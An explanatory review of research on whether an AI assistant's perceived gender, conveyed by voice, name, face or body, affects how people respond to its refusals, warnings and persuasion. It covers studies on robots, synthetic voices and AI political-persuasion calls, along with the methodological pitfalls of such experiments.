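# How an AI assistant's gendered voice and body affect whether people heed its refusals and warnings

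## What it means to heed a refusal or a warning

AI assistants such as chatbots, smart speakers and household robots sometimes refuse a request or warn the user of a danger. Developers build in refusals and warnings to prevent harm, but whether they succeed depends partly on what the user does next. Since the 1990s, researchers have studied whether people respond differently to a machine depending on whether it sounds or looks male or female. Most of their experiments concern tutoring, persuasion and first impressions, and relatively few involve refusals or warnings.

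Suppose someone cleaning a bathroom has poured bleach into the toilet and is reaching for a bottle of toilet bowl cleaner when an assistant tells them, "Don't mix those two cleaners." Some toilet bowl cleaners contain acid, and bleach gives off chlorine gas when it meets an acid, according to the Washington State Department of Health's *Dangers of Mixing Bleach with Cleaners*. Very high levels of the gas can kill. The warning might appear as text on a phone, play from a smart speaker in a man's or a woman's voice, or come from a humanoid robot. The question is whether the presentation, meaning everything about the delivery except the words, changes how likely the person is to put the bottle down.

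### Refusals and warnings

A refusal is an assistant's statement that it will not do what the user asked. A warning tells the user of a danger and, usually, what to do about it. Heeding a refusal means giving up the aim rather than pressing on or finding another way to achieve it, so an assistant can withhold its help without the user heeding the refusal. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, give ten examples of machines that refuse, including an assistant that declines to send phishing emails and a robot guide dog that ignores its blind owner's "go" because a driver is running the red light. The would-be phisher can still open a different chatbot, and the guide dog's owner can still step off the kerb. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, interviewed people who use chatbots for mental health support, and one of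 them had not heeded ChatGPT's refusals but had moved to Google's Gemini instead.

A warning withholds nothing, so it protects the person in the bathroom only if they stop pouring. Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson (2002), in *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation*, divide an effective warning into four parts: a signal word such as "DANGER", the hazard, the consequences of exposure, and an instruction for avoiding it. "Don't mix those two cleaners" has only the instruction. A listener who knows no chemistry has no reason to obey except trust in the speaker, so presentation probably matters more here than for a warning that names the gas and the injury.

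Real messages often combine a refusal with a warning. An assistant that declines to give a recipe for mixing cleaners will probably explain the danger too. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies the wording of chatbot refusals, 55% of refusals offered an alternative or a change of topic, and 39% went ahead and supplied one. A user who takes the safer offer has dropped the original aim and so has heeded the refusal. Tang and colleagues count a redirection as a refusal even when the assistant never says it is declining. That definition suits their subject, but it makes heeding hard to judge, because a user who does not notice a refusal can hardly be said to accept or reject it.

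Whether people heed an assistant is separate from whether they push back by arguing with it, interrupting it, repeating the request or insulting it. People react to the face threat in a refusal, which can damage their self-image or sense of freedom. One man whom Tang and colleagues interviewed was furious when ChatGPT would not discuss something with him, because he thought of it as a friend. Looking back, he thought ChatGPT had been right to tell him to seek help. Someone else might say nothing and still do what the assistant warned against.

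More heeding is not always better, because a voice that made people obey every refusal would also make them obey mistaken ones. Slavkovik and colleagues argue that users should be able to override some refusals, for instance when only the person giving the order is at risk, but not when bystanders are in danger. Their example is a surgeon who judges a risky approach necessary after a medical robot has declined it.

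### From a voice to a response

Gender can affect whether people heed an assistant only through four steps. The assistant presents a gender cue, such as pitch, a name, hair or clothing, and the user perceives a gender from it. That perception may affect whether the user judges the assistant to be competent, bossy or trustworthy, and that judgement may then change how the user responds to the message.

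The chain can break at any step, and it can also start without the designer. *Robot's Gendering Trouble* (Perugia and Lisy, 2022), a review of 35 papers on humanoid robots with 3,902 participants in all, separates "encoding", in which designers give a robot gender cues, from "decoding", in which users assign it a gender. Perugia and Lisy note that users assign a gender even when designers gave no cues, as people have done with the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Users also assign gender to assistants that communicate in text. They typically perceive ChatGPT as male, as Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) report from earlier work, though an emphasis on its emotional support can reverse this. The text message in the bathroom is therefore not a genderless baseline for comparing the voices. Perugia and Lisy also found that a robot's gender had its strongest effect on stereotyping and did not affect how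 much people liked or accepted the robot, so a stereotype can evidently form without changing much else.

Researchers who study warnings use the communication-human information processing model. *Preface to the Special Issue* (Mayhorn and Wogalter, 2010) describes it as a sequence in which a source sends a message through a channel, and the receiver must notice it, keep attending, understand and remember it, believe it and feel motivated before acting. A block at one stage prevents the later ones. Stereotypes about the speaker would mostly affect whether the receiver believes the message. But a voice can also affect whether the receiver notices the message, because some voices are easier to hear over a running tap. If a higher-pitched voice got more people to stop, it might be because they heard it better rather than because of what they think of women.

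### Two theories behind the experiments

The idea that computers are social actors (CASA) is that people apply to computers the social rules they use with one another. *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) argues that people do so "mindlessly", without believing that the machine deserves it. In a classic experiment on gender by Nass, Moon and Green (1997), 40 people used computers that talked. The voice was the only hint of gender, and the researchers did not deceive anyone about its source. Participants still rated a female-voiced computer as more knowledgeable about love and relationships, and a male-voiced one as more knowledgeable about computers and technology. If the same holds for today's assistants, whatever leads people to dismiss a warning from a woman, or from a man, will also lead them to dismiss one from a smart speaker with a voice of that gender.

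People may no longer treat computers socially. In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) repeated a 1994 experiment on politeness. The original had ten people per group, and participants rated a computer tutor higher when they filled in the evaluation on the same machine than when they used an identical one next door (5.6 against 4.5). Heyselaar tested 132 people and got 5.7 in both groups. Heyselaar suspects that people treat only novel technology socially, but also allows that participants may now assume all computers are connected, and so were polite on both. The desktop had no voice and did not call itself "I", so the result is weak evidence about a talking assistant. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that people will still treat chatbots socially, because chatbots are new and give richer social cues.

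A closer test, *Voice accentedness, but not gender, affects social responses to a computer tutor* (Jones and Zellou, 2024), updated the 1997 tutoring study with 85 American students, commercial synthetic voices and new facts on the same two topics. The voice's gender made no significant difference to what students remembered or how they rated the tutor.

Role congruity theory makes a more specific prediction about authority. Eagly and Karau (2002), in *Role congruity theory of prejudice toward female leaders*, proposed that people see a mismatch between what they expect of women and what they expect of leaders. They proposed that people therefore think women less suited to lead and judge leaderly behaviour less favourably when a woman shows it. If so, people would react worse to a blunt order from a female manager than to the same order from a male one. Koenig (2007), in *Testing and Extending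 Role Congruity Theory of Prejudice*, states the principle more generally, as a clash between the stereotype of any group and the demands of a role. A meta-analysis by Koenig and colleagues (2011), *Are Leader Stereotypes Masculine?*, found that people still pictured leaders as masculine, but less so than in earlier decades.

In the bathroom case, the theory's answer depends on how the listener takes the message. A female voice fits the stereotype if the listener hears a household tip, while a male voice fits better if they hear an order or a point of chemistry. People also expect an assistant to serve, so a refusal may be jarring in any voice.

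### Four kinds of outcome

Experiments on voice and gender measure different things under similar names. Ratings are the easiest to collect: participants read, hear or watch an assistant, often as onlookers with nothing at stake, and score it. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people evaluated an AI system's responses over 18 exchanges. They were most satisfied with true answers, less with false ones and least with refusals, even though they recognised the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. These ratings don't measure whether anyone would have accepted a refusal, asked another chatbot or acted on a false answer. Ratings may also be lower straight after a refusal than later. In a small survey by Tang and colleagues, 53 users and mental health professionals rated descriptions of refusals on a seven-point scale from harmful to helpful,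 and put the short-term effect at 3.49 and the long-term effect at 4.07.

Stated intentions come closer to conduct, since the researcher asks what the person would do, but people often do otherwise. Prestwich and colleagues (2015) cite a review of exercise, condom use and cancer screening in which a median of 47% of those who intended to act did not. Only 7% of those with no such intention acted anyway. *The Intention-Behavior Gap* describes a meta-analysis of experiments in which medium-to-large changes in intention changed behaviour by only about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.36). The gap may be narrower for a simple warning, because putting down a bottle takes a second, while health habits take repeated effort. It could well be wider for a refusal, because the wish behind the request may last for days.

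Attitude change is a change in what someone believes or favours, such as coming to think that mixing cleaners is dangerous. In one study in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with an AI raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points. Yet the effects on attitudes and on signing were uncorrelated, and prompting the AI to supply information made it relatively more effective at changing attitudes but not at getting signatures. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), an AI changed attitudes by 5.9 points more than professional fundraisers did, and its advantage extended to donations of real money. These results are compatible, because an AI may change both attitudes and actions on average even if the conversations that change attitudes most are not the ones that produce the most action. By the same reasoning,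 the voice that best convinces people that mixing cleaners is dangerous need not be the one that best stops them from doing it.

Observed behaviour matters most for safety, but it is the hardest evidence to get. Wogalter and colleagues say designers should ideally test every warning by watching whether people comply in real settings, but they concede that cost and risk usually rule this out. For example, it would be unethical to let volunteers mix bleach with acid. A researcher could instead stage the task with harmless liquids or use virtual reality, which Mayhorn and Wogalter mention as a way to study compliance without physical danger. The kind of behaviour measured also matters. People who sign a petition or give to charity are doing something they were asked to do, whereas heeding a refusal or warning often means giving up something they already wanted to do. An effect of voice on donations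 would therefore not establish that voice also affects heeding.

### Reading the results

Reports of these experiments often refer to main effects and interactions. A main effect is the average difference that one factor makes across all the other conditions. An interaction means that the effect of one factor depends on another. Suppose an experiment compares two voices and two kinds of warning, and counts the people who stop what they are doing. The main effect of voice is the difference between the two voices in how many people stop, averaged over both kinds of warning. There is an interaction if the difference between the voices changes with the kind of warning.

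| | Warning about cleaners | Warning about wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Female voice | 70% stop | 50% stop |
| Male voice | 50% stop | 70% stop |

Each voice stops 60% of people on average, so there is no main effect of voice. The choice of voice still matters, because the female voice stops 20 percentage points more people than the other voice for cleaners and 20 points fewer for wiring, an interaction of 40 points.

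The stereotype that Nass and colleagues reported was an interaction between the gender of the voice and the topic. Jones and Zellou could test for it because they varied gender, accent and topic together, in eight combinations. For competence ratings, the interaction was in the direction of the stereotype but not statistically significant (p = 0.11), and with 85 participants the study could easily have missed a small effect. Students rated the voices with a Spanish accent as less competent, so indifference to the tutor's voice does not explain the null result for gender.

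A manipulation check tests whether participants perceived what the researchers meant to vary. For a voice, researchers ask listeners whether they heard a man, a woman or neither. Jones and Zellou started with a sound test, in which students had to tell "host" from "toast" and "coast", but that only checked that the students could hear. Without a manipulation check, a null result might mean that gender has no influence or that listeners didn't hear the voice as the intended gender. Researchers do best to ask at the end, because asking earlier would reveal what the experiment is about.

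## How users come to hear or see an assistant as male or female

A designer who wants an assistant to seem female can give it a high-pitched voice, a woman's name or long hair. Designers can leave out these cues, but they have less control over the gender that users assign. UXmatters' *The Sound of Silence* (2018) describes a designer who created a voice she intended to be genderless, but whose client kept referring to it in feminine terms.

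Removing gender cues does not guarantee neutrality either. In one experiment that Perugia and Lisy review, a robot wore a man's hat, pink earmuffs or neither. Participants rated it as more male when it wore neither than when it wore the man's hat.

Experiments on decoding mostly stop at ratings, so they do not show whether anyone heeds the assistant.

### Pitch and other features of the voice

Listeners judge whether a voice is male or female partly by its pitch, which depends on its fundamental frequency, the number of times the vocal folds vibrate each second. *Gender Ambiguity in Voice-Based Assistants* (Mooshammer and Etzrodt, 2022) gives averages of 100–120 hertz for men and 200–220 for women, and says human voices at around 145–165 hertz can be ambiguous. Listeners also use formants, the resonances of the vocal tract. Men have longer vocal tracts on average, so their formants are lower.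 For the same vowel, a woman's formants are typically 1.15 to 1.2 times as high as a man's. To change a voice's gender convincingly, a designer has to shift both pitch and formants.

In *Designing Robot Identity*, Dennler, Kian and colleagues (2024) tested how much pitch alone affects a voice's perceived gender. They played 65 people six synthetic voices from Amazon, each raised or lowered at random by up to three semitones. Pitch significantly changed the perceived gender of only one voice, Kendra. At the same pitch of 125 hertz, listeners heard Kendra, Joey and Matthew as masculine, Joanna and Kimberly as ambiguous, and Salli as feminine.

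As expected, most of the voices kept their gender, because the researchers stayed within three semitones to keep the voices sounding natural, and the average man and average woman are about eleven semitones apart. Kendra, however, went from masculine to feminine as its pitch rose. On a scale from −3 (masculine) to +3 (feminine), it averaged −0.97 at 116–128 hertz, 0.75 at 128–143 hertz and 2.27 at 143–164 hertz. Human voices can be ambiguous in almost exactly that last band, yet listeners heard Kendra there as clearly feminine, so a designer can't make a voice neutral just by setting it to 155 hertz.

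### Names, faces and bodies

Researchers use voice more than any other gender cue. Perugia and Lisy counted 28 studies that varied a robot's voice, 16 that varied its name, six its facial features, three its clothes, two its hairstyle and two its body shape. Many studies, including 19 of the 28 on voice, changed several cues at once, so it is hard to tell which cue produced the effect.

Some cues are enough on their own to make a robot seem male or female. One team called its robot Taylor throughout and changed only the pronoun, which changed the gender people assigned. This matters for assistants that communicate in text, because a name or pronoun can make a written warning seem to come from a male or female speaker. Another team altered only the outline of a drawn robot. It looked female with a narrow waist and narrower shoulders, and male with a straighter waist and broad shoulders.

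Designers tend to make a face look female by giving it thinner eyebrows and redder lips. In *The design of neutrality*, Reina, Guidi and Parlangeli (2026) used subtler computer-generated faces, without the hair, make-up or clothing that usually signal gender. They showed three masculine, three feminine and three neutral faces to 359 people, about a third of them non-binary. The face's gender had no significant effect on how forceful, caring, likeable or attractive the avatar seemed, or on whether people wanted to interact with it. The participants' own gender mattered much more. Across all the faces, non-binary people's willingness to interact averaged 2.77 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.20 for women and 4.52 for men.

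Reina and colleagues suggest that the facial cues may have been too weak to trigger stereotypes. They relied on 30 raters in an earlier study for the gender of each face and did not ask the new participants what gender they saw. The participants may therefore have missed the gender of the faces, or noticed it and not cared.

### A robot's voice, clothes and job

Dennler and colleagues then compared cues directly, first by showing 93 people pictures of Quori, a humanoid robot whose makers intended its body to be gender-neutral. Its masculine outfits had padded shoulders, a tie and pointed lapels, and its feminine ones had narrower shoulders, a soft bow and rounded lapels. People saw the outfits as intended, but they rated the undressed robot about as feminine as the robot in feminine clothes. Asked to pick the most feminine of three robot hotel receptionists, 51 chose the undressed robot and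 40 the one in feminine clothes. Some mentioned the undressed robot's slimness or curves. The ratings of the dressed robot can't be attributed to clothes alone, because the researchers also gave it a matching face with each outfit.

In the main experiment, 273 people watched two 90-second videos. In one, the robot was a medical professional giving a patient instructions, and in the other it was a hotel receptionist taking instructions from a guest. Each participant saw the robot with one of three appearances (masculine, feminine or undressed) and heard one of three versions of the Kendra voice. Voice had a much larger effect than appearance. After excluding variance explained by other factors, voice accounted for 25% of the variance in femininity ratings for the medical robot and 35% for the receptionist. Appearance accounted for about 4% in the medical video. It had no significant overall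 effect on femininity ratings in the receptionist video, or on masculinity ratings in either video.

When the robot's voice was ambiguous, its job affected how masculine or feminine it seemed. Clothes made the medical robot seem more masculine and less feminine, but made the receptionist robot seem less masculine. This comparison combined the masculine and feminine outfits, so the style of the clothes can't easily explain the difference. The clothes probably made the job more obvious, and people then applied their stereotypes about who does that job. In the earlier picture study, only one of 29 people thought the undressed robot could do medical work, compared with 12 of the 64 who saw it in a lab coat.

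People assigned the robot a gender, but this apparently did not change how they judged it. Neither its voice nor its appearance significantly affected how warm, competent or discomforting they found it.

### Voices designed to be ambiguous

If people infer a robot's gender from its job, they might also infer an ambiguous voice's gender from what it talks about. Mooshammer and Etzrodt tested this with 343 German speakers. An assistant called Kim, a name Germans give to both boys and girls, told them a fact about airplanes, penguins or love in a male, female or ambiguous voice. The researchers made all three voices from a single synthetic one by changing its pitch and formants.

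On a five-point scale from male to female, the ambiguous voice averaged 2.82, close to the middle. But only 20% of those who heard it chose the midpoint, while 46% leaned male and 34% female. Some of that 20% may have been unable to judge, because the midpoint meant either "neither" or "I cannot judge". Still, people were less certain about this voice than about an ordinary one. About a quarter placed it at either end of the scale, whereas about 90% placed the male and female voices at the matching end. Mooshammer and Etzrodt also cite results for Q, another voice designed to be ambiguous. Half of 4,500 people rated it as ambiguous, and the rest were split equally between male and female.

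The topic had no significant effect on the gender people heard in Kim's ambiguous voice. However, people who considered their topic feminine rated the voice about two points more female than those who considered it masculine. Mooshammer and Etzrodt take this as a sign that people use context to decide the gender of an ambiguous voice. But the researchers randomly assigned only the topic, not people's view of it, so some listeners may have heard a woman and then decided that the topic was feminine.

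*New study! How visuals shape the way we perceive voice assistant gender* (2025) summarises stronger evidence about context, from an experiment on Quinn, a Siri voice that Apple introduced as gender-neutral. In a video, 73 native Chinese speakers who knew English heard Quinn speak from a laptop. A painting of a landscape, a woman or a man stood on the desk behind it. With the landscape, the voice's average rating was 0 (neutral) on a scale from −2 (male) to +2 (female), though only 17% of individual ratings were neutral. With the woman's portrait, the average rose to 1.04.

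The man's portrait did not make the voice sound male. The average was 0.52, slightly towards female and not significantly different from the result with the landscape. The researchers speculate that years of assistants with female voices had made a woman easier to imagine. That is plausible, but each group had only about two dozen people. The experiment also used just one portrait of each gender, so something particular to those paintings could also explain the difference.

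### Default voices

Users hear an assistant's default voice unless they change it, and for years that voice was usually female. Mooshammer and Etzrodt cite a 2019 count in which about 70% of voice assistants offered only a female voice. But Siri's default voice in 2018 was male on Arabic, Dutch, French and British iPhones, according to UXmatters. Apple added a voice called Quinn as an option for English-speaking users in 2022. These figures predate the spoken modes of today's chatbots, so they describe what users had grown used to rather than what they hear now.

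A product's name doesn't reliably indicate what gender its users perceive. Two Siri users may hear different voices, and people can also disagree about the same voice. In one study that Mooshammer and Etzrodt cite, 20% of participants called Alexa neutral or something other than male or female, despite its female name and default voice. Researchers studying whether users heed an assistant's warnings need to record which voice each user heard and ask what gender they perceived.

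### When a neutral condition is not neutral

Researchers sometimes include an ambiguous voice as a baseline for comparing male and female ones. It is a neutral baseline only if listeners hear it as neutral, and an average rating can't establish that, because half the listeners may hear it as female and half as male. Suppose they do, and suppose 70% of people stop mixing cleaners when a female voice warns them and 50% when a male voice does. Then 60% will stop when the ambiguous voice warns them. The researcher might conclude that the voice had removed the influence of gender, even though every listener had responded to a voice they heard as male or female.

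Asking each listener what they heard would reveal the split but not fully solve the problem, because researchers can randomly assign which voice people hear but not how they perceive it. In Mooshammer and Etzrodt's experiment, older listeners tended to hear the ambiguous voice as more female. If older people are also more careful with bleach, the voice might seem more effective when people hear it as female, even if its perceived gender has no effect.

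The wording of the question also affects the answer. People who must choose between "male" and "female" can't report that a voice sounded like neither. On a single scale from male to female, an assistant that seems both masculine and feminine gets the same middle rating as one that seems neither. Dennler and colleagues asked about masculinity and femininity separately. For voices alone, the two ratings were almost exact opposites, so a single scale would have lost little. For a robot with a voice and a body, they were much less closely related.

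Perugia and Lisy found that 37% of the studies they reviewed never checked what gender participants perceived. A study can also pass such a check without participants seeing its "male" version as male. In one study of robot faces, the "male" face scored 5.50 and the "female" face 6.07 on what was probably a seven-point scale from masculine to feminine. The difference was statistically significant, but participants had placed both faces towards the feminine end.

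### The problem with one voice per gender

Comparing one male voice with one female voice can mislead even when everyone hears the intended gender, because any two voices also differ in speed, clarity, accent and apparent age. Most researchers in Perugia and Lisy's review used the male and female voices that came with commercial software, and few explained their choice. The invented figures below show how differences like these can distort an experiment that counts how many people heed a warning.

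| | First voice | Second voice | Third voice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female voices | 65% | 50% | 56% | 57% |
| Male voices | 55% | 60% | 56% | 57% |

Across all six voices, there is no difference between the genders, but a researcher who tested only the first voice of each gender would report a ten-point advantage for women, and one who tested only the second pair would report the same advantage for men. Recruiting more listeners wouldn't help, because testing 10,000 people on the same two voices would only measure the difference between those two more precisely.

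One remedy is to use several voices for each gender and to account for variation between voices, as well as between people, in the statistical analysis. Reina and colleagues did this for faces, with three in each category. Three is still a small sample, so they could have missed a modest effect of gender.

The other remedy is to make the male and female versions from one original voice, as Dennler and colleagues did, and also Mooshammer and Etzrodt. This keeps the accent and manner of speaking the same, although the processing may make one version clearer or more natural than the other. Dennler and colleagues found no significant differences in clarity or realism between the versions of Kendra. But they had chosen Kendra because it was the only one of their six voices whose perceived gender changed with pitch, and people might respond differently to another voice. An experiment on warnings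 could combine the two remedies by making male and female versions of several original voices.

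## Whether a male or a female voice persuades more

Early experiments with talking computers and robots suggested that hearing an assistant as a man or a woman may affect how convincing listeners find it. The largest recent experiment on political persuasion found no overall difference between male and female voices, although female voices may lose some credibility on subjects that people associate with men.

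### Early experiments with computers and robots

In a 1997 experiment with 40 people, Nass and colleagues tested whether praise is more persuasive in a male voice. One computer tutored each participant, and a second computer with a different voice then praised the first one's teaching. Participants rated the tutor as significantly more competent and friendlier when a male voice praised it than when a female voice gave the same praise. A warning resembles this praise in that the listener often has to accept a judgement they can't check.

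Forty people is a small sample. If 20 of them heard each voice, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, which is larger than most effects in psychology. Small experiments that find a significant effect also tend to overstate it, because a smaller one would not have been statistically significant. The later tutoring study by Jones and Zellou had about twice as many participants and found no significant effect of the tutor's gender, so the 1997 results may exaggerate how strongly today's listeners respond to a voice's gender.

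In *Persuasive Robotics*, Siegel, Breazeal and Norton (2009) measured donations as well as ratings. Visitors to the Museum of Science in Boston met a humanoid robot that spoke in a male or a female voice. According to the project's MIT Media Lab web page, the robot looked androgynous and asked for a donation to support technology distribution during a five-minute meeting. Visitors had received five one-dollar bills and could keep whatever they didn't give. Perugia and Lisy list 134 participants, 76 of them men.

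Men were significantly more likely to give money to the female robot than to the male one, while women showed little preference. On average, men gave the female robot $2.78 and the male robot $1.96, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. Women gave the female robot $2.47 and the male robot $2.61. None of the differences in amount were statistically significant.

Women gave more often to the male robot when they were alone, but to the female robot when someone was with them. This difference is hard to interpret because dividing 134 people by their gender, the robot's gender and whether they were alone leaves an average of only 17 in each group.

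The design had other weaknesses. The researchers tended to use one voice for a long stretch before switching, because visitors filling in the questionnaire could hear the robot. One voice may therefore have had more generous visitors. They also had one actor record each voice, and Perugia and Lisy note that the researchers did not check which gender visitors perceived. Still, this is one of the few experiments to measure compliance with a spoken request, though handing back a few dollars received minutes earlier is easier than abandoning a job halfway because of a machine's safety warning.

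### Studies that found no difference

Bryant, Borenstein and Howard (2020) showed 150 people a video of the humanoid robot Pepper with a male, female or neutral voice and name. The robot's gender had no significant effect on how much people trusted it or how competent they thought it was. With about 50 people in each group, the study would probably have detected a difference of more than half a standard deviation, but it could easily have missed a smaller one.

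Much of the research on robots has the same limitation. Perugia and Lisy concluded that a robot's gender affects stereotyping but not likability or acceptance. People may expect a female robot to be better at caring for children, for example, without liking it any more or less than a male one. But the 35 papers they reviewed averaged only about 111 participants each, and a two-group experiment of that size can reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more. Perugia and Lisy also described the results instead of pooling them in a meta-analysis, so their review could have missed a small effect that was consistent across papers.

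The participants were not very representative either. About 60% of the papers had samples of young adults, presumably university students, and a fifth had samples of children. None reported any non-binary participants. Almost all the outcomes were ratings, so even a reliable null result would be weak evidence of what people do when a robot tells them to stop.

### An experiment with 4,300 phone calls

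In a 2026 *PNAS* study, Ethan Busby and colleagues at Brigham Young University and Purdue University investigated why many studies find women less politically persuasive than men. Their experiment was large enough to detect small effects. Dolan (2026) explains in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive* that a human speaker's voice is hard to separate from what they say and how they phrase it. Men and women sometimes argue differently, and even trained actors struggle to suppress gendered habits of speech in a live conversation, whereas an AI can make the same case in either voice.

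The researchers recruited about 4,300 US adults through the survey company Verasight in May and June 2025. For both national defence and aid to the poor, participants first said whether government spending did more harm or good, whether it should rise or fall, and whether it strengthened democracy. The researchers combined the three answers on each issue into one attitude score. They then grouped people by gender and party, and within each group randomly assigned half to discuss defence and half to discuss aid.

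Each participant then spoke to an AI with a male or female voice for two or three minutes. A Russian news summary, Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), describes how the calls worked. The system transcribed the person's words, sent them to OpenAI's GPT-4o and read out the reply in one of 14 synthetic voices with various accents. The AI first asked for the person's opinion and then gave several arguments for the opposite view. Participants knew beforehand that they would be talking to an AI, but the caller did not say it was one. Afterwards, they answered the attitude questions again.

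On average, the calls moved people towards the AI's position, and male and female voices moved them about equally. People changed their views more on defence than on aid. Women changed theirs more than men did, but listeners' gender can't be randomly assigned, so another difference between the men and women may explain this.

This null result is more informative than the earlier ones. People did change their minds, so a voice's gender could have made the persuasion stronger or weaker. Because the experiment used 14 voices, one unusually good or bad voice is unlikely to have hidden an effect of gender. The experiment also had more participants than all 35 papers in Perugia and Lisy's review combined. About 2,150 people heard each gender, which gave it a good chance of detecting a difference of only 0.09 standard deviations, provided that voices of the same gender were about equally persuasive.

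An earlier study by an overlapping team suggests that tailoring and interaction, like voice, matter less than researchers expected. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared a generic political message with messages that an AI tailored to the individual or delivered as an interactive conversation. Neither approach was clearly more persuasive than the generic message.

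### Female voices on masculine subjects

Busby and colleagues could also test role congruity theory, since people tend to associate defence with men and aid to the poor with women. If listeners doubt a speaker whose gender doesn't suit the subject, male and female voices could be equally persuasive on average even though each was less persuasive on some arguments.

Two versions of the study describe the penalty for female voices differently. An earlier abstract, *The Sound of Persuasion*, reports "important penalties" for female voices that took political positions at odds with gender stereotypes, but no such penalty for male voices. A conference listing by Preece, in *Gender, Political Persuasion, and Generative AI*, uses the same wording. According to Век, the published paper reports a small loss of persuasiveness when female voices defended some positions that people associate with men,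 and treats this as an exploratory result that needs further testing.

The caution seems right. In exploratory analyses, researchers look for patterns beyond their main test, often by comparing many subgroups. When there is no real effect, about one comparison in 20 will still appear to show one at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Subgroups are also smaller than the full sample, so even this experiment could reliably detect a difference between two voice effects only if it was about twice as large as the smallest overall effect it could detect.

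The positions are also hard to compare because the researchers chose the voice at random but not the position. The AI argued against whatever the participant already believed, so a female voice arguing for more defence spending was talking to someone who wanted less. People who want less may respond to women's voices differently from people who want more, whatever the voice is arguing for.

Videira and DeAndrea (2026), in *Gender and Task Alignment Influences the Credibility of Feminine but Not Masculine...*, found a similar asymmetry in ratings. Participants rated the credibility (competence, trustworthiness and goodwill) of assistants that appeared male or female and performed a stereotypically masculine or feminine task. They had no overall preference for female assistants. However, assistants that people perceived as very feminine were the most credible of all on feminine tasks and the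 least credible on masculine ones. The task made no difference to the credibility of assistants that people perceived as masculine.

This does not prove that perceived femininity caused the difference, because the researchers could control how an assistant looked or sounded but not how feminine each person thought it was. People who see an assistant as very feminine may be the ones who rely most on stereotypes, and so might be more likely to doubt it on a masculine task.

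Still, two different methods produced much the same pattern, which makes a small penalty for female voices more plausible than either result would alone. A simple mismatch between the assistant's gender and the task's would not explain the pattern, because masculine assistants were not penalized on feminine tasks. Perhaps people accept a male voice as an expert on almost anything but a female voice only on certain subjects. If the pattern extends to warnings, the subject of a warning would affect people's trust in a very feminine assistant but not in a masculine one.

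### Whether people favour their own gender

People tend to like others who resemble them, which psychologists call similarity-attraction, so they might find an assistant more convincing if it shares their gender. Clifford Nass's group found some support for this with synthetic speech. In a choice task, women were more persuaded by a voice they perceived as female than by one they perceived as male, and they rated the female voice as more trustworthy.

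Siegel and colleagues found the reverse. Visitors generally rated the robot more credible, trustworthy and engaging when its voice was of the opposite sex. Most of the effect on trust and engagement came from men, who trusted the female robot significantly more than the male one. Women's preference for the male robot was slight and could easily have been due to chance. One actor's recording may have been better than the other's, but that alone can't explain why men and women responded differently, since both heard the same two recordings. The robot kept a single voice for long stretches, which might explain it if the men and women who came on different days differed in other ways.

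More recent work leaves the question open. In *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions*, Hackney, Zangari and colleagues (2026) review studies in which a shared gender improved trust and rapport, including one that measured people's intentions to take up wellness practices. They conclude that the effect depends on the agent's voice, its appearance and the context. In their own experiment, 388 people each heard an introverted and an extroverted voice of the same gender. Listeners could tell which of the two female voices was more extroverted, but they could not do so consistently for the two male voices. The experiment used only one voice of each kind, so this result may reflect those four voices rather than a general difference between men's and women's voices.

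A commercial test of political advertising shows that results from a single male or female voice can mislead. Grow Progress' *Case Study* compared four voiceovers for an advertisement about drug prices. The synthetic male voice raised support for voting Democratic by nine points and the synthetic female voice by one, while the human female voice raised it by nine and the human male voice by seven. The synthetic male voice had the largest effect on men and the human female voice had the largest effect on women. This fits a preference for one's own gender, but that can't be the whole explanation for women, because the synthetic female voice did poorly overall.

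Similarity may matter more when it goes beyond gender. University of Cincinnati's *AI can clone your voice. Why that's powerful — and dangerous* (2026) describes research in which similar voices were more persuasive. Voices can also be alike in accent, age and manner of speaking, so a shared gender might contribute little on its own.

Studies may also disagree because of some other characteristic of the listener, such as how powerful they feel. Hospitality Net's *Gender Characteristics of Service Robots Can Influence Customer Decisions* describes research in which a service robot's apparent gender mainly affected customers with a low sense of power, who were more open to influence from a "male" robot. Men and women may differ in how powerful they feel in a shop, a museum or a laboratory, and a study that recorded only their gender could mistake the effect of that difference for a preference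 for one gender of voice.

### Tone, pitch and familiarity

The effect of a voice's gender may also depend on how the voice speaks. *The AI Voice Assortment Problem* (Jia, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports five randomised field experiments with 123,946 chatbot calls to customers. The voice's gender mattered only in combination with its emotional tone. Gentle and stern tones worked better than coquettish ones, and affirmative statements worked better than questions. The effects varied with the customer's gender, the product's price, the type of city and whether the call came on a weekday or at the weekend, and the researchers found no voice that was best for everyone.

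Some of the finer differences may not recur, because the experiments compared so many combinations. But like the political calls, these experiments don't support the idea that one gender is generally more persuasive, and they reached people outside a survey. They also add tone to the list of differences that can distort a comparison between one male voice and one female voice.

Pitch can matter even between speakers of the same gender. *Persistence of voice pitch bias against policy differences* describes an online experiment in which voters tended to prefer the lower-voiced of two otherwise identical candidates. The preference was stronger between two men than between two women. Earlier experiments that Dolan cites found that people associate deeper voices with strength, competence and age.

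Male voices showed no advantage in persuasion in the political calls, even though they are usually lower. This may differ from elections because voters choosing a candidate are judging the speaker, while people deciding what they think about defence spending can judge the arguments. Likewise, listeners probably judge a warning by its reason if it gives one, and otherwise by the speaker.

*Gender-Ambiguous Voices and Social Disfluency* (2024) found, in five preregistered studies with 3,684 adults, that people rated products less favourably when a gender-ambiguous voice described them than when a clearly male or female voice did. The researchers attribute the lower ratings to unease, which low familiarity with the voices best explained. If so, the difference in ratings may shrink as people get used to such voices. The finding also shows that a voice can affect how people judge what it describes,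 even though the choice between an ordinary male voice and an ordinary female one seems to make little difference.

### From persuasion to refusals and warnings

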